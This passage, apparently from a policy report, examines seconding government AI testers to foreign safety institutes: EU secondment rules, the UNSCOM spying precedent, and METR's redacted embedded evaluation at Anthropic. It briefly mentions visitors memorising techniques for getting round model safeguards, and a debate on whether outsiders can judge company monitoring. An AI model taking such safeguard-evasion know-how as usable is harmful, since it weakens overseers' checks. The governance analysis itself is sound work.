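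These notices show that the posts existed, but not how many people filled them or whether they tested any models. One of the 2024 posts was in unit A.2, which handles regulation and compliance, and the 2025 post was in unit A.4; neither is the safety unit, A.3. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the safety unit at more than 40 people, in an office of more than 140, so 20 national experts would be a considerable presence. The office may come to depend less on experts from national governments as it hires its own staff. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract agent jobs during 2027, mainly in A.2 and A.3.

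### The EU's rules as a worked example

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008* (2008) sets the terms for seconded experts throughout the Commission. The Commission revised it in 2010 and amended it again in its *Commission Decision of 18.8.2014* (2014). The terms described here are from the 2010 version.

Under Article 7, experts must act solely in the interests of what were then the European Communities. They may not seek or take instructions from any outside government, including the one that still pays their salary. They need authorisation to disclose anything they learn at work that is not already public, and they owe the EU loyalty and discretion after they leave.

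A secondee on these terms at an AI institute could still reduce home bias. The rules require experts to work impartially and to advise their superiors, so an expert who saw that a domestic model had received fifteen prompts and a foreign model only one would have good grounds to object. The objection would be most useful before the team scored anything. A tester from Seoul might also notice a script rejecting correct answers in Korean, which nobody else in the office could read.

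A manager could still publish the slanted comparison over the expert's objection, though. Under Article 6, seconded experts assist the Commission's own staff and can't hold middle or senior management posts, even to stand in for their boss. Only the Commission approves the results of their work.

Withheld findings are a much harder problem. Suppose the host team discovers that a model from its own country can break into hospital networks, and its government decides to keep this secret. The health ministry in the secondee's home country is about to buy the model. Under the rules that make secondees acceptable to the host, the secondee can't warn the ministry without the host's permission, and the ministry can't instruct the secondee to look for such findings.

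Seconded staff might not even be allowed to report that the host institute lacks access to a model. Under rules like the EU's, someone seconded from a third state to UK AISI during the 2026 hold on access could not have told anyone at home that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 until the news was public.

Seconded experts at the Commission have a limited right to publish. They must tell their head of unit in advance, and the head of unit has 30 working days to object by showing that the text would seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If there is no objection, the expert may publish. This makes it harder for a host to suppress criticism merely because it is embarrassing. But a warning about an unreleased model could be out of date after six weeks of waiting, and the procedure does not suspend the duty of confidentiality.

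Seconded experts can take their skills home. The Commission owns the rights in whatever they produce, so a tester could not bring back the code. But the tester would remember how to read a transcript and which settings tend to ruin a score. These skills would help a government that can't judge a published methodology by itself. The returning expert could point out what was missing from a foreign institute's public report without revealing anything learned in confidence.

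A relying state could ask for one exception to the secondee's duty of confidentiality, the right to confirm that a test took place. The institute could then no longer stay silent about a test and let the ministry assume that none was run. It might still have good reasons to withhold the result, but the ministry would know to ask about it, and confirming the test would not reveal any dangerous method.

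A secondee could break the rules and secretly report home. The Commission may end a secondment without notice if the expert or the employer breaches its obligations, so the sending state could probably do this only once. Doing so would also make later applicants from that state less welcome.

### Nationality, clearance and pay

Some secondees would never get access to the most important models. The EU's rules normally admit only nationals of EU or EFTA states (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), or of countries in accession talks that have an agreement with the Commission. A Kenyan tester would need a special exemption. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) leaves empty the boxes that would have opened the post to the EFTA countries or to others. Experts also need security clearance before they start if the host department thinks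 its work requires it.

A national institute can be stricter about what foreign secondees see. The US generally grants security clearances only to its own citizens. US export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's version 5 models in June 2026, a foreign secondee at US CAISI could therefore have lost access to them even while working at the institute.

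Ordinary precautions against leaks also limit what a secondee learns. METR, the American nonprofit that tested Mythos 5.1, gives each unreleased model a code name, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. It also keeps the code for each evaluation in a separate copy that only the people working on it can open, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In an institute with similar practices, a visitor might work near another team for months without finding out which model it was testing. Before agreeing to send anyone, a relying state should therefore ask which projects and records its expert will be able to open.

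Cost is another barrier to secondment. The European Commission's *SNE Privacy Statement* confirms that secondees stay on their employer's payroll throughout a secondment of six months to four years, or six years in exceptional cases. The Commission usually pays them allowances, but it can also take "cost-free" experts, who receive none. An institute that used only cost-free experts would mostly get them from rich countries. The United Nations had this problem in the 1990s with staff that governments lent it for free. Developing countries objected that they could not afford to send many, and in 1997 the General Assembly voted to restrict the practice.

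### Nuclear inspectors and the inspectorate in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long relied on governments for some of its specialists. It calls those governments pay for "cost-free experts". The agency's statute forbids its staff to take outside instructions or reveal industrial secrets, and member states agree not to influence them. These terms, which are close to the EU's, allow the agency to use a specialist from a nuclear power without that person becoming an informant for their government.

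States can also influence which inspectors the IAEA sends them. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors without ending inspections altogether. A developer might similarly accept testing by a foreign institute but object to a secondee from a particular country, and an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill would find it hard to reject the objection.

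The inspections in Iraq show what a host has to fear from seconded staff. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments and could not easily have hired people with the same skills. The borrowed experts kept asking about imports of material for growing bacteria, which helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had had a biological weapons programme.

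In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In March, the Post reported that American agencies had placed agents and hidden equipment in the inspection teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. The inspectors had left the country in December 1998, and the reports made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should go back. At the end of 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led the new body, was willing to receive intelligence from governments but would not supply any to them. The new body's inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002.

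An AI institute that takes in an ally's tester runs a much smaller risk than Iraq did, but it can't rule out that the tester also works for an intelligence service. A single visitor could memorise a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and if the developer found out, it might stop sharing unreleased models with the institute. Hosts therefore have a legitimate reason to want loyalty and confidentiality clauses. They would more easily accept a right to report a short list of agreed facts, in writing and with a copy to the host, than a general right to report home.

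### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an observer in AI testing is an outside evaluator working inside a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like that of employees. Anthropic said it gave this access because it could not publish safety-relevant information that would help malicious actors or competitors.

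Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. The company compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. This comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there only at Anthropic's invitation.

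METR had been working at Anthropic since August on a separate assessment, under terms that gave the company wider redaction rights. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

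Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the estimate, but they know that evidence is missing and roughly what it is. The EU's rules give seconded experts no such right to disclose redactions and whether their findings depend on them.

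METR's access also revealed a difference in framing. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version expressed less certainty. The central estimate in that version was just under two, and a figure above two was described as plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate, but readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the figure was to two.

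In a related review of what this meant for safety, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). So an embedded outsider can publicly disagree with its host about an important judgement, at least while the host tolerates it.

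Other governments saw only the redacted text. The British parliament's business and technology committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. A smaller state that relies on foreign evaluations has little chance of obtaining the evidence if a parliament in a country with its own leading institute can't.

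A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) questioned METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke its access at will, and that its people were too close to Anthropic's. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Its November findings show that it was willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, but the worry about revocable access remains. A government secondee's access would be harder to revoke if the post rested on a treaty or a contract between states.

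Placing a secondee in an institute also gives less access than placing one in a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who test only the finished model can't see risks that arise while a company is using it internally, or judge whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo, a private evaluator, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. If UK AISI receives only a nearly finished model, an expert seconded there from a relying state such as Kenya or Japan will see no more than that.

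EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to propose what governments could do to support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent. States that rely on foreign evaluations will want to know whether it lets foreign governments nominate any of the evaluators.

### What a small state gives up

A country with few AI testers loses a large share of its capacity when it sends one abroad, even if the host pays the rent. A state with four testers loses a quarter of its capacity while one is away. If the expert returns and makes all four 10% more productive, the team gains 0.4 person-years of work each year and makes up for a one-year absence in two and a half years. If the expert takes a job with the host or with a developer, the state may never recover the loss. Large employers also struggle to hire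 these experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the office's difficulty in building its team to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states, and reported that the office had not yet hired a head for its safety unit.

A returning expert may also have come to see things more as the host does. Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015) surveyed national officials on secondment to the European Commission. These officials had reason to stay loyal to their own governments, but were more attached to the Commission than one might expect. In an international body, this attachment may reduce home bias, because staff who identify with the whole organisation have less reason to favour one member. In a national institute, it could lead a secondee to excuse a tilt towards the host country's models as normal practice. The survey measured loyalty,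 not how often officials overlooked mistakes, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Shorter postings would limit this drift, but an expert who leaves after three months has barely learned the software. The sending state could instead post the expert for a year or more and arrange regular calls with a colleague at home about methods that are already public. These calls would keep the expert in the habit of questioning the host's choices without breaching confidentiality.

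Several small states could also share one post. If five governments each paid a fifth of the salary and took turns nominating the expert, each would lose a tester for only one term in five. The agreement with the host would have to let the expert brief all five, and the host would probably insist on a veto over who joined the group.
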